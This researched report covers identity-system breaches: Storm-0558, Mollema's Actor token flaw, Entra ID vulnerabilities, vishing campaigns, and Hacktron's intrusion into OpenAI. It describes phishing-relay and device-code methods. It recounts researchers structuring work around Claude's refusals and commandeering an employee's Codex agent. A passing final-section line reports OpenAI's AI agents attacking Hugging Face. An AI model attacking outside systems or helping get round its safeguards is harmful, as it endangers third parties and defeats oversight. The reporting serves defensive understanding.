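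In the corrected post, Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that "operational errors" let the key leave the signing environment and that the group found it through the engineer's account, but the post no longer includes the evidence that seemed to support this. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still working through them when the Board finished. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group obtained the key, and it could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

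### What the Board concluded

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It listed several ways Microsoft could have stopped or limited the attack. If staff had kept replacing keys, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. A correct check in the mail system would have limited the group to consumer accounts. Microsoft might also have caught the forgeries itself if it had looked for tokens that did not match those its software produced.

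The Board's comparison with other cloud companies is a stronger criticism than its list of failings. The list was drawn up in hindsight, and the Board conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable. Google records many tokens when it issues them and checks later requests against the record, so a forged token has no matching entry. Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair. Amazon derives narrow signing keys that authorize only a specific action. Every practice the Board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers, so Microsoft could hardly argue that they were impractical.

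A record of issued tokens would protect Calder's Microsoft email but few of its 200 applications, because outside vendors cannot use it. Replacing keys more often and giving each a narrower scope would help protect all of them.

The Board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It also recommended that cloud companies give customers security logs at no extra charge, keep them for at least six months, and publish a CVE for every flaw, including those that require no action from customers. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, later wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations.

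### A token that worked in the wrong tenant

In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that let him act as an administrator in tenants unrelated to his own. He explains it on his website in *One Token to rule them all*.

It involved a kind of token that Microsoft's services use among themselves. Suppose Exchange, the mail service, fetches a document for Ines from another Microsoft service. An old internal system gives Exchange an "Actor token", signed by Entra ID and valid for 24 hours. Exchange attaches an unsigned note naming Ines as the user it is acting for, and the other service accepts the note because it comes with the signed token. Whoever holds an Actor token can therefore claim to be any user in that tenant.

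The service that receives an Actor token has to check that the token and the user belong to the same tenant, but the Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing tenants, did not. Mollema changed the tenant in one of his tokens as a test, expecting the token to be refused. Instead he got an error about an unknown user, which suggested that the interface had accepted the token. When he used a real user's details, it returned data from another of his test tenants.

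An attacker with their own tenant could have done the same to Calder. The other details they needed were public or easy to guess. Acting as Calder's top administrator, they could have taken over the whole tenant, including its mail and files. No setting at Calder would have prevented it, because Actor tokens bypassed the customer's login rules.

Mollema tried the individual steps only in tenants he was allowed to use. He thinks the attack would probably have failed against Microsoft's separate clouds for governments and certain countries, which have their own signing keys. He could not test this, but it fits the Board's argument for limiting what each key can be used for.

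The missing check closely resembles the one in the Storm-0558 case. Both times the signature was genuine, but the software did not confirm that the token was valid for the account it opened. This time an attacker would not have needed to steal a key, because Entra ID itself would have signed the token.

### Why the logs would have shown little

Microsoft did not log requests for Actor tokens, and even if it had, the entries would have appeared in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's. It also kept no general log of requests to the Azure AD Graph. A limited preview of such a log existed, but Mollema knew of no tenant that had access to it. An attacker could have copied Calder's lists of users, administrators, login rules and applications without leaving any record that Calder could see.

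SecurityWeek called such an intruder "invisible", which is accurate for one who only read data. Changes usually left an entry in the tenant's audit log, but the entry seemed to come from a genuine administrator. Mollema noticed that these entries could be identified because they combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange. He and two other researchers wrote and published a search for this pattern so customers could check their past logs.

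Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide on July 17, which is very fast for a change to a system with so many users. On August 6 it also stopped customers from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface through the route he had used. Microsoft published the CVE on September 4, and Mollema published his account on September 17.

Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, according to Mollema. This is the best evidence available, since Microsoft can see activity that customers can't, but he does not report what the records cover or how far back they go. He also argues that the design should never have existed, and notes that Microsoft has not disclosed how many of its services still use such tokens.

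Practical 365's *Death by Token* gives the flaw's severity score as 10.0, the maximum, and criticizes Microsoft for overlooking it throughout the security program the company had started after Storm-0558. The program was then 20 months old. The criticism is reasonable because a missing check on tokens was the kind of error that had let Storm-0558 in.

### Code execution without a login, August 2026

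The third flaw could have been more serious than either of the others, but Microsoft has disclosed much less about it. On August 20, 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a bulletin on CVE-2026-69836, which also had a score of 10.0. The flaw was in deserialization, the step in which a program turns received data back into working objects. If the program does not check the data first, an attacker can craft data that makes it run the attacker's instructions. Exploiting this flaw required no account and no mistake by a user.

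Running code in a login service can be as powerful as holding its signing key, but Microsoft has not said whether this flaw could have given an attacker that much power. Its bulletin does not specify which part of Entra ID had the flaw, when the flaw first appeared, or when Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft's machine-readable advisory (2026) credits the discovery to Robert Fitzpatrick, one of the company's engineers.

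Microsoft initially marked the flaw as exploited. Markovic (2026) reported this on August 21 in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* and noted that Microsoft had not disclosed who the attackers were, how many organizations they had reached or what they had done. The news was alarming for companies that used Entra ID, but it gave them nothing to act on.

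The same day, Microsoft changed the entry to "No" and added that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. It made the change after a reporter asked for comment, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw* (2026). A spokesperson told the outlet that Microsoft had fixed the problem and that customers did not have to do anything, but did not explain the original entry. Jones (2026), in *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID*, also noted that Microsoft did not immediately explain it. In the revision note, Microsoft called the correction "an informational change only" without giving a reason, and no fuller explanation has become public.

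A clerical error is the most likely cause. The bulletin also rates exploitation as "less likely" and working attack code as unproven. The revision note lists no change to those ratings, so they were presumably in the first version, where they would have contradicted the claim of a real attack. Still, customers have to take the revised version on trust, as they did the first.

CVE-2026-69836 was one of several severe flaws in Entra ID that year. In May Microsoft disclosed another with a severity score of 10, which also required no login, according to the security firm STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026). In September it disclosed a way around authentication with a score of 9.1 (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-62916*, 2026) and a missing permission check with a score of 9.9 (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-83941*, 2026). Microsoft had fixed all three and reported no exploitation.

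This list alone doesn't show that Entra ID is getting worse. Cloud companies used to fix such flaws without announcing them, but Microsoft now publishes many that require no action from customers, as the Board recommended. By November 2025, it had published 53 such bulletins that year, according to its documentation. More bulletins may mean more flaws, a better search for them, or more openness, and outsiders can't separate these causes.

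### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after the Storm-0558 intrusion. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Several of the initiative's goals closely match the failures the Board described. The progress in this table comes from Microsoft's documentation, with figures from its November 2025 report, except for the move to hardware modules, which Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) dates to September 2024.

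| Weakness in 2023 | Progress that Microsoft reports |
|---|---|
| Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, then stopped | Hardware security modules hold the keys, and replacement is automatic. About 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID use "confidential computing", which shields data in memory |
| Mail developers left out a check on tokens | Standard libraries check more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft, up from about 90% in April 2025 |
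| Microsoft accepted tokens it had not issued | Validation against stored records, with "high coverage for critical tokens" |
| One key covered all consumers | Narrower keys for "many key types" |
| No logs showed how the key left | Central collection of security logs, with a two-year retention policy |

The work on keys is probably the most valuable part. Microsoft never learned how the 2016 key got out, so it could not just close that route. Keeping keys inside a hardware module protects them against many routes, including crash dumps, and replacing them often limits how long a stolen key works.

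The gains on token checks are harder to judge. Standard libraries prevent the mistake that the mail developers made, but Microsoft does not say what the remaining 6% of tokens give access to. An attacker would look for services that still check tokens with their own code, and these are likely to be old. The Azure AD Graph was also an old interface, and Mollema found its flaw about three months after Microsoft reported the 90% figure.

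Microsoft has also removed old tenants like the one where the Russian password-spraying attack began. It had deleted 5.75 million inactive tenants by September 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, and more than 6.3 million by April 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). It then retired another 560,000 by November 2025.

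Microsoft published its latest progress report in July 2026. Its summary, *Securing our future* (2026), reports that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and that phishing-resistant MFA covers 99.97% of its pairs of users and devices. "Cross-boundary credential isolation", which means removing secrets that would let an intruder move from one tenant or environment to another, had reached 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. These are large improvements, but Cloudflare had replaced about 99.9% of its stolen credentials when an intruder got in with the rest. Microsoft does not give the total number of secrets, so the 98.7% figure doesn't show how many remain.

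Overall progress looks slower. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five of 28 objectives as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. If the total is still 28, ten objectives are in none of these groups almost three years after the initiative began.

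All of these figures come from Microsoft, which also chose the objectives and decides when it has met them. The Board had wanted CISA to check each year which of the recommended practices the large cloud companies used and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. Customers could rely on such a check far more than on a company's account of its own progress.

### One fix for everyone

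One advantage of a shared login service is that the provider can fix a flaw for all its customers. When Microsoft corrected the Actor token flaw, it protected every tenant within three days, and Calder did not have to install anything or know there was a problem. If thousands of companies had run their own copies of the software, each would have had to apply the fix. Some would have taken months, and attackers could have studied the fix to learn how to break into companies that had not yet applied it.

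But every tenant was also exposed until the fix arrived, and afterwards customers could not check for themselves whether anyone had used the flaw against them. How much customers can check depends largely on who found a flaw.

Some evidence of the Storm-0558 theft came from outside Microsoft. The State Department, one of the victims, had its own logs, investigators obtained a copy of a server the attackers had rented, and the Cyber Safety Review Board could compare Microsoft's account with others. Without that evidence and the Board's questions, Microsoft's crash-dump explanation might have stood for much longer.

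In Mollema's case, outsiders got less evidence but a good explanation. Mollema did not work for Microsoft, so he could describe the flaw, publish the dates of the fix and give customers a search to run. The search can find only changes to a tenant, so an empty result doesn't prove that nobody read the tenant's data.

Discovery by Microsoft's own staff is best for security, since the company can fix the flaw before anyone outside knows about it, but it leaves customers with the least information. For CVE-2026-69836, they have a score, one sentence on the type of flaw and the word "No". Microsoft does not explain whether "No" means it searched complete records and found nothing, or had few records to search. Mollema's case shows that the second is possible, because as late as 2025 parts of Entra ID kept almost no logs that customers could see.

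## Phone phishing against company logins, 2025–2026

Criminals can get into a company's applications by phoning an employee and talking them through a login on a copy of the company's login page. Security companies call this voice phishing, or vishing. It doesn't require a flaw in Entra ID or a breach at Okta. During 2026 several groups used it to steal companies' data, then demanded money not to publish it.

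### How the call works

Suppose a man calls Ines on her personal phone and says he works at Calder's IT help desk. He tells her that her login settings are out of date and that she will lose access today unless she updates them. He texts her a link to a page with Calder's logo on it, and she enters her username and password.

In *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, Okta researcher Bordjiba (2026) infers the probable next steps from the code of one such fake page. The caller or an accomplice receives the password within seconds and types it into Calder's real login page while Ines watches a loading screen. When Entra ID asks for a second factor, that person switches the fake page to match. If Entra ID requires a code sent by text message, the fake page asks Ines for it. If Entra ID displays a number to enter in her authenticator app, the fake page displays the same number. Number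 matching is meant to stop people from approving logins they did not start, but it may not protect Ines because she thinks she started this one.

Other fake pages relay the login automatically and copy the session token. If the company accepts no weaker login method, passkeys stop both kinds of page, because a passkey works only on the genuine site.

Microsoft has also seen callers use device codes, which normally let people log in on devices such as televisions. The caller starts a login on their own computer, reads the resulting code to an employee and asks the employee to enter it on Microsoft's website. Entra ID then issues the caller's computer a token for the employee's account. Checking the web address would not reveal the attack, because the page is real.

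These calls leave little evidence. In an incident described by the security company Bridewell, an employee received the call on a personal phone from what appeared to be a New York number. If the employee also opens the link on that phone, the employer's security software doesn't detect it. Microsoft's investigators sometimes had only the employee's memory of a call or text to explain how a break-in began.

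### From one login to many applications

Microsoft published a timeline of one such intrusion in September 2026. The attacker passed MFA a minute after starting to log in, and a minute later opened the page that lists the applications the employee could use. By the fourth minute, they had looked at the employee's security settings. Between the 11th and 50th minutes, they repeatedly connected to the company's document sites and the employee's mailbox, and also logged in to a portal for virtual desktops and an internal business application. Microsoft cautions that login records do not prove that the attacker opened or downloaded any particular document.

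Single sign-on gave the attackers access to each of these applications without a further break-in. According to the security company ReliaQuest, an attacker can reach email, files, personnel records and customer data this way without malware.

Attackers also try to keep their access. In the intrusions Microsoft studied, they usually registered their own phone number or authenticator app on the employee's account. One attacker registered an app and used it to log in days later. In a case it connects to ShinyHunters, Obsidian Security found that the attacker had enrolled a simulated Android phone named "Passkey". An alert then flagged the session for opening an unusual number of applications in a short time.

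Microsoft found that attackers generally took fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, over several hours or days. It thinks this slow pace helped them blend in with normal use. The burst of application logins at the start may therefore be easier to notice than the copying that follows.

### ShinyHunters, from Salesforce to single sign-on

ShinyHunters is the name most often attached to these attacks. In 2025 the group used phone calls to reach customer data that companies kept in Salesforce, and Google acknowledged that its Salesforce data was affected, according to Krebs on Security (2025). By then, investigators thought ShinyHunters had merged with two other groups, Scattered Spider and Lapsus$. Lapsus$ had taken over an Okta support contractor's computer in 2022. Members of all three groups came from the Com, a mostly English-speaking criminal community on Telegram and Discord.

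Live operators were running fake login pages before this campaign. Since October 2024, Okta had tracked a group that used them mainly against cryptocurrency companies, and also against marketing and sales software firms. Okta warned companies relying on a password and a phone prompt.

In January 2026 callers used the method against a much wider range of companies. They posed as IT staff and told employees to update their MFA settings, according to findings by Google's security firm Mandiant reported in Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026). The fake pages collected passwords and codes, and the callers then registered their own device. Many of the pages' web addresses combined the company's name with "sso" or "internal". The targets included users of Okta, Google and Microsoft logins.

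Silent Push's *Special Alert* estimated that more than 100 companies were targeted. The estimate was based on a surge in attack infrastructure, so it is better evidence of the attackers' plans than of their success. Far fewer companies acknowledged a problem in January. TechNadu reported that ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for the calls and said it had published records from three companies. ZeroFox's *Possible ShinyHunter SSO Phishing Campaign Identified* (2026) covers the companies' responses.

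| Company | Records the gang claimed | What the company acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, business data | 2 million | A breach, reportedly |
| SoundCloud, music streaming | 30 million | An incident |
| Betterment, investments | 20 million | An incident |

A company can acknowledge an incident without confirming the gang's count of stolen records or that the theft began with a phone call to a single sign-on user. The gang also has a reason to exaggerate, because a bigger theft makes its threat stronger.

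### Passkey enrollment as a pretext

Some callers in January were already offering to help employees set up passkeys. In May, Microsoft began letting administrators run campaigns that remind employees to enroll a passkey as they log in, and in some circumstances the reminders are on by default. An employee who has just seen one has less reason to doubt a caller who brings up passkeys.

Bordjiba describes a group that had used this pretext since April against companies in food, technology, healthcare, cars, construction and aviation. Its page leads the employee through a fake passkey enrollment. It asks them to save a "recovery key" made of random words and then confirm the last word, a step that Microsoft's real process doesn't have. Bordjiba thinks this step keeps the employee busy while the attacker enrolls their own passkey on the account. Microsoft then emails the employee a genuine notice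 that the account has a new passkey, as the employee expects.

Microsoft, by contrast, says that enrolling a passkey was often not the attackers' real aim, and that they used the story mainly to get employees onto a fake login page or to make them enter a device code. The attackers in its cases typically added phone numbers and authenticator apps.

Microsoft's evidence is stronger because it comes from intrusions into customers' accounts. Okta had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts, so it had to infer the attacker's actions from the fake page's code. Both descriptions may be right, because Microsoft says that several groups use these methods and Okta analyzed only one group's page.

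Microsoft also found that the attackers often registered a generic domain about passkeys or SSO and put the target company's name in front of it, so they could reuse the domain against many companies. In a smaller number of cases, they used a hijacked account to send messages about passkeys to the victim's colleagues on Microsoft Teams, who had much more reason to trust these messages than a call from a stranger.

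### Overlapping groups and changing names

Security companies divide these callers into groups differently, so the number of groups is hard to determine. Google follows a group that emerged in early 2026 and first called itself BlackFile. The group mainly targets companies that use Microsoft 365 or Okta, according to Larsen, McLellan and colleagues. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* treats the extortion names Falcon, Helix, Pink and Redact as fronts for this group. Microsoft instead describes Helix as the work of people who split from BlackFile. It says another group, which it calls Storm-3121, breaks into accounts for both ShinyHunters and Falcon.

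Microsoft's version suggests a market in which some people make the calls and others run the extortion. Bridewell notes that the merged group has described a similar division of work, in which Scattered Spider gains access and ShinyHunters steals the data and demands payment. If the work is divided this way, the name on a ransom demand may be of little help in identifying the caller.

The calls continued under various names through the summer and autumn. In August, TechRadar's *Top US hedge funds targeted by major vishing campaign* named Blackstone, KKR and the exchange operator CME among the targets of BlackFile, by then called Redact. In September, The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) covered another cluster of help-desk calls, aimed at executives. In November, *Dialing for Data* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks'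 research team, Unit 42, described similar attacks on healthcare and finance.

Police action has not stopped the calls. According to the security company Huntress, Dutch authorities arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man whom the FBI describes as one of ShinyHunters' alleged leaders, and a court ordered him held for 90 days. ShinyHunters said he had "no association" with the group. ShinyHunters' leak site, where it published stolen data, also went down after police disrupted the group. In late November, a message saying ShinyHunters was back appeared on a new site, but Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* that the claim was unverified.

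### INCEPTION, November 2026

A leak site called INCEPTION appeared in mid-November 2026. It first listed the chipmaker AMD, Cigna Healthcare, the medical supplier Henry Schein, the payroll company Paychex, and PepsiCo. It added the car-parts chain AutoZone on November 19 and the carmaker Lucid Motors on November 21.

According to *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* (Reyes, 2026), none of the seven companies had publicly confirmed a breach by November 24. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence either way, because a gang can list a company it never broke into, and a company that has lost data may need more than a week to find out what happened.

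The security company ReversingLabs found evidence that someone had at least prepared to attack the companies on the list. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of its findings, *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026), someone registered fake login addresses for the listed companies 3 to 20 days before each appeared on the leak site. Most of the addresses combined a company's name with "legal" or "law", so the callers presumably posed as legal staff. Intended victims saw a copy of their company's login page, while other visitors landed on the company's real login page or website, so a security researcher who opened the link would probably see nothing wrong.

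ReversingLabs listed 21 addresses it had confirmed as part of the campaign, 41 it strongly suspected and 4 it suspected less strongly. Some imitated OpenAI, Anthropic, Netflix, Nintendo, Starbucks and other well-known companies. A fake address shows that somebody prepared for an attack, but not that anyone called the company's employees or that a call worked.

Okta linked the new data leak site, INCEPTION, to a cluster of phone phishing activity that it had followed since March and calls O-UNC-053. Data stolen from the cluster's targets had previously appeared on ShinyHunters' site, and INCEPTION was now listing the cluster's targets, according to a report by Okta researchers Moussa Diallo and Katie Nickels covered in The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). The callers had switched from help-desk themes to legal ones in October,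 and had kept registering fake addresses after police disrupted ShinyHunters.

Okta concluded that the cluster had "very likely changed their brand affiliation". Its *Threat Intelligence* (2026) blog defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%, which is higher than the "moderate" confidence that Reyes attributes to Okta. Diallo and Nickels also wrote that the cluster's attacks were resulting in stolen data. This supports the claim that the gang has real victims but does not confirm a breach at AMD or any other named company.

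INCEPTION denies any connection to earlier groups. It argues that independent criminals share private tools, and that overlapping targets and the use of the same web services don't prove a link. The point about shared services is fair, since anyone can register an address with the same company, but it doesn't explain why data from the same callers' targets would move from one leak site to the other. INCEPTION also has an obvious reason to deny a link, because police are pursuing ShinyHunters.

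The denial and Okta's finding may both be partly true. Okta's evidence is about the callers, who could have started supplying a new gang without joining it, much as Storm-3121 supplies both ShinyHunters and Falcon. ReversingLabs did not connect INCEPTION to any older group.

### Stolen application secrets and service firms' clients

Another campaign that November used Entra ID but required no phone calls. In *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*, Jones (2026) reports that the security company Todyl found a lone hacker using stolen application secrets to log in to the Microsoft 365 and Azure environments of managed service providers, which many smaller companies pay to run their computer systems.

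The hacker tried secrets for 45 applications at about 18 organizations and gained access through at least 33 of the applications. From there they reached 27 organizations, because some of the service firms' clients were exposed too. The clients worked in energy, government, farming, transportation and construction, among other fields. The hacker searched 25 tenants, downloaded 81 files and gained access to about 2,300 mailbox items. Todyl said that the attempts were continuing.

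The hacker probably used application permissions to get from the service firms to their clients. A service firm, like the maker of Calder's backup tool, can hold a secret that gives access to the tenant of every client that has approved its application.

In a similar theft a few weeks earlier, attackers obtained a secret that connected a cloud backup service to customers' Entra tenants. The service belonged to ConnectWise, which sells software to managed service providers. The attackers used the secret to enter Microsoft 365 environments, and on October 17 ConnectWise disabled seven of its connections to Microsoft. According to Okta, Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Both campaigns used application secrets to reach service firms' customers, but there is no public evidence that the same people were responsible.

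### Why the calls are easy to reuse but hard to multiply

Thousands of companies use login pages that look much alike, so a group that has built a convincing copy of the Okta page can adapt it for another customer by changing the logo and company name. The INCEPTION callers registered their fake addresses in rapid evening batches. Unit 42 counted more than 70 since October, each made for a particular target. A less common provider offers little protection, since the callers also had a fake page for Lucid Motors, which uses a login product called NetIQ.

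In an October 2026 report, Okta argued that hackers' top priority is still to get around identity controls, even as they use more AI. Okta told companies that AI should not fundamentally change how they manage identity, and included data on how often different kinds of account takeover occur (Geller, 2026, *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says*). The argument suits Okta's business, since it sells phishing-resistant logins. But ReversingLabs, which does not sell logins, also recommended phishing-resistant ones after studying the INCEPTION campaign.

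Attackers need at least one successful phone call for each new company. Microsoft thinks they research employees and their roles before calling, and Silent Push says people, not automated systems, made the January calls. Software that could make convincing calls would make it easier to attack more companies. For now, the known targets number in the low hundreds at most, while Okta alone had about 19,000 customers by early 2024. A successful call gives attackers access to one employee's applications at one company, not to the provider's other customers.

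Phone phishing is limited by the need to persuade people, but a program can try stolen application secrets without persuading anybody. Todyl recorded bursts of 24 logins within 10 seconds.

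## How researchers reached OpenAI's code through its own login system, July 2026

In July 2026, three security researchers broke into OpenAI's public help forum and found that logins from the forum also worked for ChatGPT. They took over OpenAI employees' accounts without phoning anyone or breaching an outside identity provider, and went on to reach an internal code repository. They reported the problem the same day, and OpenAI fixed it.

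Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work at Hacktron AI, a security startup. Most of the public evidence comes from their own post, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which they published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. The Wall Street Journal later added statements from OpenAI and from unnamed people familiar with the repository.

### From the forum to the repository

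OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a discussion program whose makers also host the forum. Visitors can log in with the OpenAI account they use for ChatGPT, so OpenAI acts as the identity provider and the forum is one of the applications that rely on it.

The researchers took control of the forum's server by uploading a crafted image that exploited an outdated component. There they collected the login tokens of people who had signed in, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.

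One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change that has no effect until someone accepts it. The request, which nobody accepted, would have added "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to the researchers' social media profiles to a documentation file.

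Hacktron's timeline for July 25 shows how quickly the last steps followed one another:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request, update the report and stop testing |
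| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix |

The researchers first looked at the forum's image uploads on July 23 and reached the repository less than 72 hours later. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the first report.

Two news reports differ from Hacktron's account. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the events to June, which conflicts with Hacktron's timeline. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* mentions one employee's account, while Hacktron says it compromised several. Both counts may be right, since the researchers needed only one account with a GitHub connection.

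### Why the login flaw mattered more

The image flaw alone would have given the researchers control of a help forum, where most content is already public, and perhaps some private messages and email addresses. The login flaw gave them employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and whatever those employees had connected to them.

Calder's payroll system should refuse a login statement that Entra ID issued for the expense application, but at OpenAI, a login issued for the forum gave access to ChatGPT.

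OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw, as The Hacker News noted in September, so the exact mistake is unknown. ChatGPT may have failed to check which application a token was for, or the login system may have issued tokens to the forum with far more power than the forum needed. Hacktron calls the problem a "misconfiguration", which fits either explanation.

Companies usually protect a system according to what it contains, so few would guard a help forum as carefully as their source code. This is sensible only if an attacker who breaks into the forum can't use it to reach other systems. At OpenAI, forum logins also opened employees' Codex accounts, so the forum needed as much protection as the code.

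The employees could have done little to protect themselves, since they had only signed in to their own company's forum. Stronger MFA would probably not have helped against stolen tokens.

### A lab as its own identity provider

Calder buys its login service from Microsoft, while OpenAI runs one for the public. Some OpenAI employees had linked accounts on that public service to the company's code. The OpenAI case resembles the Storm-0558 theft, in which Microsoft's mail service accepted a consumer signing key for business accounts. In both, something that should have worked only for consumer accounts gave access to an organization's internal material.

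An identity provider also takes on risk from every application that accepts its logins. Trent (2026) reports in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that Hacktron believes a break-in at any other service using the same login path would have had the same result. The researchers demonstrated this only with the forum. But if the flaw was in OpenAI's login system, as everyone involved says, the forum was probably not the only way in.

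Deutscher writes that the same login system controls employees' access to sensitive internal systems. If so, the flaw could have been more serious than the demonstration suggests. But the researchers reached the code through Codex's existing connection to GitHub, and their post does not describe logging in directly to an internal system.

Because OpenAI ran its own login service, it could fix the flaw for every user within a day, without first persuading a supplier that there was a problem. By contrast, BeyondTrust had needed 17 days to get Okta to confirm the 2023 breach.

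Outsiders can check even less of this case than they could of Storm-0558, because the only detailed account comes from the three people who found the flaw. Hacktron says the flaw exposed anyone who logged in to the forum before the fix, but has not established when the exposure began or whether somebody else found the flaw first.

### The connection between Codex and GitHub

A stolen ChatGPT account ordinarily exposes a person's conversations. This employee's account was much more valuable because it was connected to GitHub. Codex had its own permissions there, so the researchers did not need the employee's GitHub password.

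People also connect Codex and ChatGPT to Slack and email. rootxharsh and colleagues write that they could in theory have reached these too, but they demonstrated access only to GitHub.

Other incidents in 2026 exposed the same connection. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a separate flaw in Codex, since fixed, that could expose its GitHub tokens. An attacker with such a token might have moved from one repository to another, especially at companies that had given Codex broad permissions. Criminals were also already collecting the kind of access that Hacktron used. In June, The Hacker News described an add-on for Codex, with more than 29,000 downloads a week, that had been secretly sending its users' Codex login tokens to an attacker's server.

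### How much of OpenAI's code was exposed

People familiar with the repository told the Journal that it contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make its models faster and more capable. They said it does not contain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which labs protect separately. The public account includes no evidence that the researchers came close to accessing the weights.

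It is less clear how much the researchers read. Trent writes that they proved their access "without reading source". Hacktron makes the weaker claim that they avoided learning anything sensitive, which is compatible with opening a few files. According to 张, they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realized they might come across sensitive data. OpenAI said its review of GitHub had found only "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes.

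The researchers spent at most two hours in the employee's account. A spy with the same access would have had no reason to stop when they did, and could probably have learned a good deal even in that time by looking for particular algorithms. It is unclear whether a spy could have copied the whole repository without setting off an alarm.

The pull request shows only that the researchers could submit a change to OpenAI's internal code. An employee would still have had to accept it. A malicious change disguised as routine work might have had a better chance of being accepted than one signed by a security company, but the researchers did not try that.

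### What Claude did and what people did

Many headlines gave the credit to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Its part was important but limited to the first break-in.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the software the forum used for images, and it found that security fixes were missing. Over several sessions, it failed to write an attack that worked reliably against a normally configured forum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and the new model produced a working attack in about three hours, according to Trent. The researchers adapted the attack and had control of OpenAI's forum by the next morning.

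The researchers did the rest of the work themselves. They decided to investigate AI companies, picked OpenAI and its forum, and noticed that image uploads were a promising place to look. They also found the login flaw and decided how far to go. Claude refused to write attacks on live systems, so they had to organize the work around its refusals.

The sources disagree about how the researchers found the login flaw. 张 says they were surprised that the forum's tokens worked on ChatGPT. The researchers say in their post that they attacked the forum because they suspected its login could lead to other OpenAI services. They may have suspected this and still been surprised at how well it worked. If they did suspect it, their knowledge of OpenAI's login system mattered at least as much as Claude's skill with the image flaw.

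Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, said that anyone could use such tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. His remark appears in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Pedhapati similarly described his team as ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex.

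The three understate their expertise. They are professional security researchers who had studied Discourse before, and the version of Opus 4.8 they used was open only to qualified security workers, according to 张. Still, the new model finished overnight a task that might once have taken a specialist weeks. Trent reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI for its whole investigation of the image component, including its work on many other companies' products.

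### The bounty and OpenAI's response

OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on September 1 and marked the report as resolved. Its bounty program explicitly excluded tests of the forum, and OpenAI commented that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Some reports said the team had worked within the program, but this was true only of the login flaw.

A plausible reason for the exclusion is that the forum runs on another company's servers, which OpenAI may not have had the right to invite strangers to attack. But the researchers say that to test their suspicion, they needed control of a service that used OpenAI's login. Someone who followed the rules might never have found the flaw, and the rules would not have stopped a criminal.

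Trent thinks the payment was far too small for a flaw that exposed employees' accounts and internal code. He cites another commentator's guess that a hostile buyer would have paid a thousand times as much, though he does not vouch for the number. OpenAI's comment doesn't really answer this criticism, because the login flaw the award did cover was the more dangerous of the two. However, Hacktron got worldwide publicity, which was probably worth more to it than the bounty.

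OpenAI responded by moving a quarter of its production engineers to defensive security work, according to 张. He or she attributes the decision to both this case and an incident about two weeks earlier, when OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September OpenAI also disclosed some earlier security incidents and announced a new disclosure policy. Its president, Greg Brockman, said an audit had found several serious problems and that the company had fixed them.

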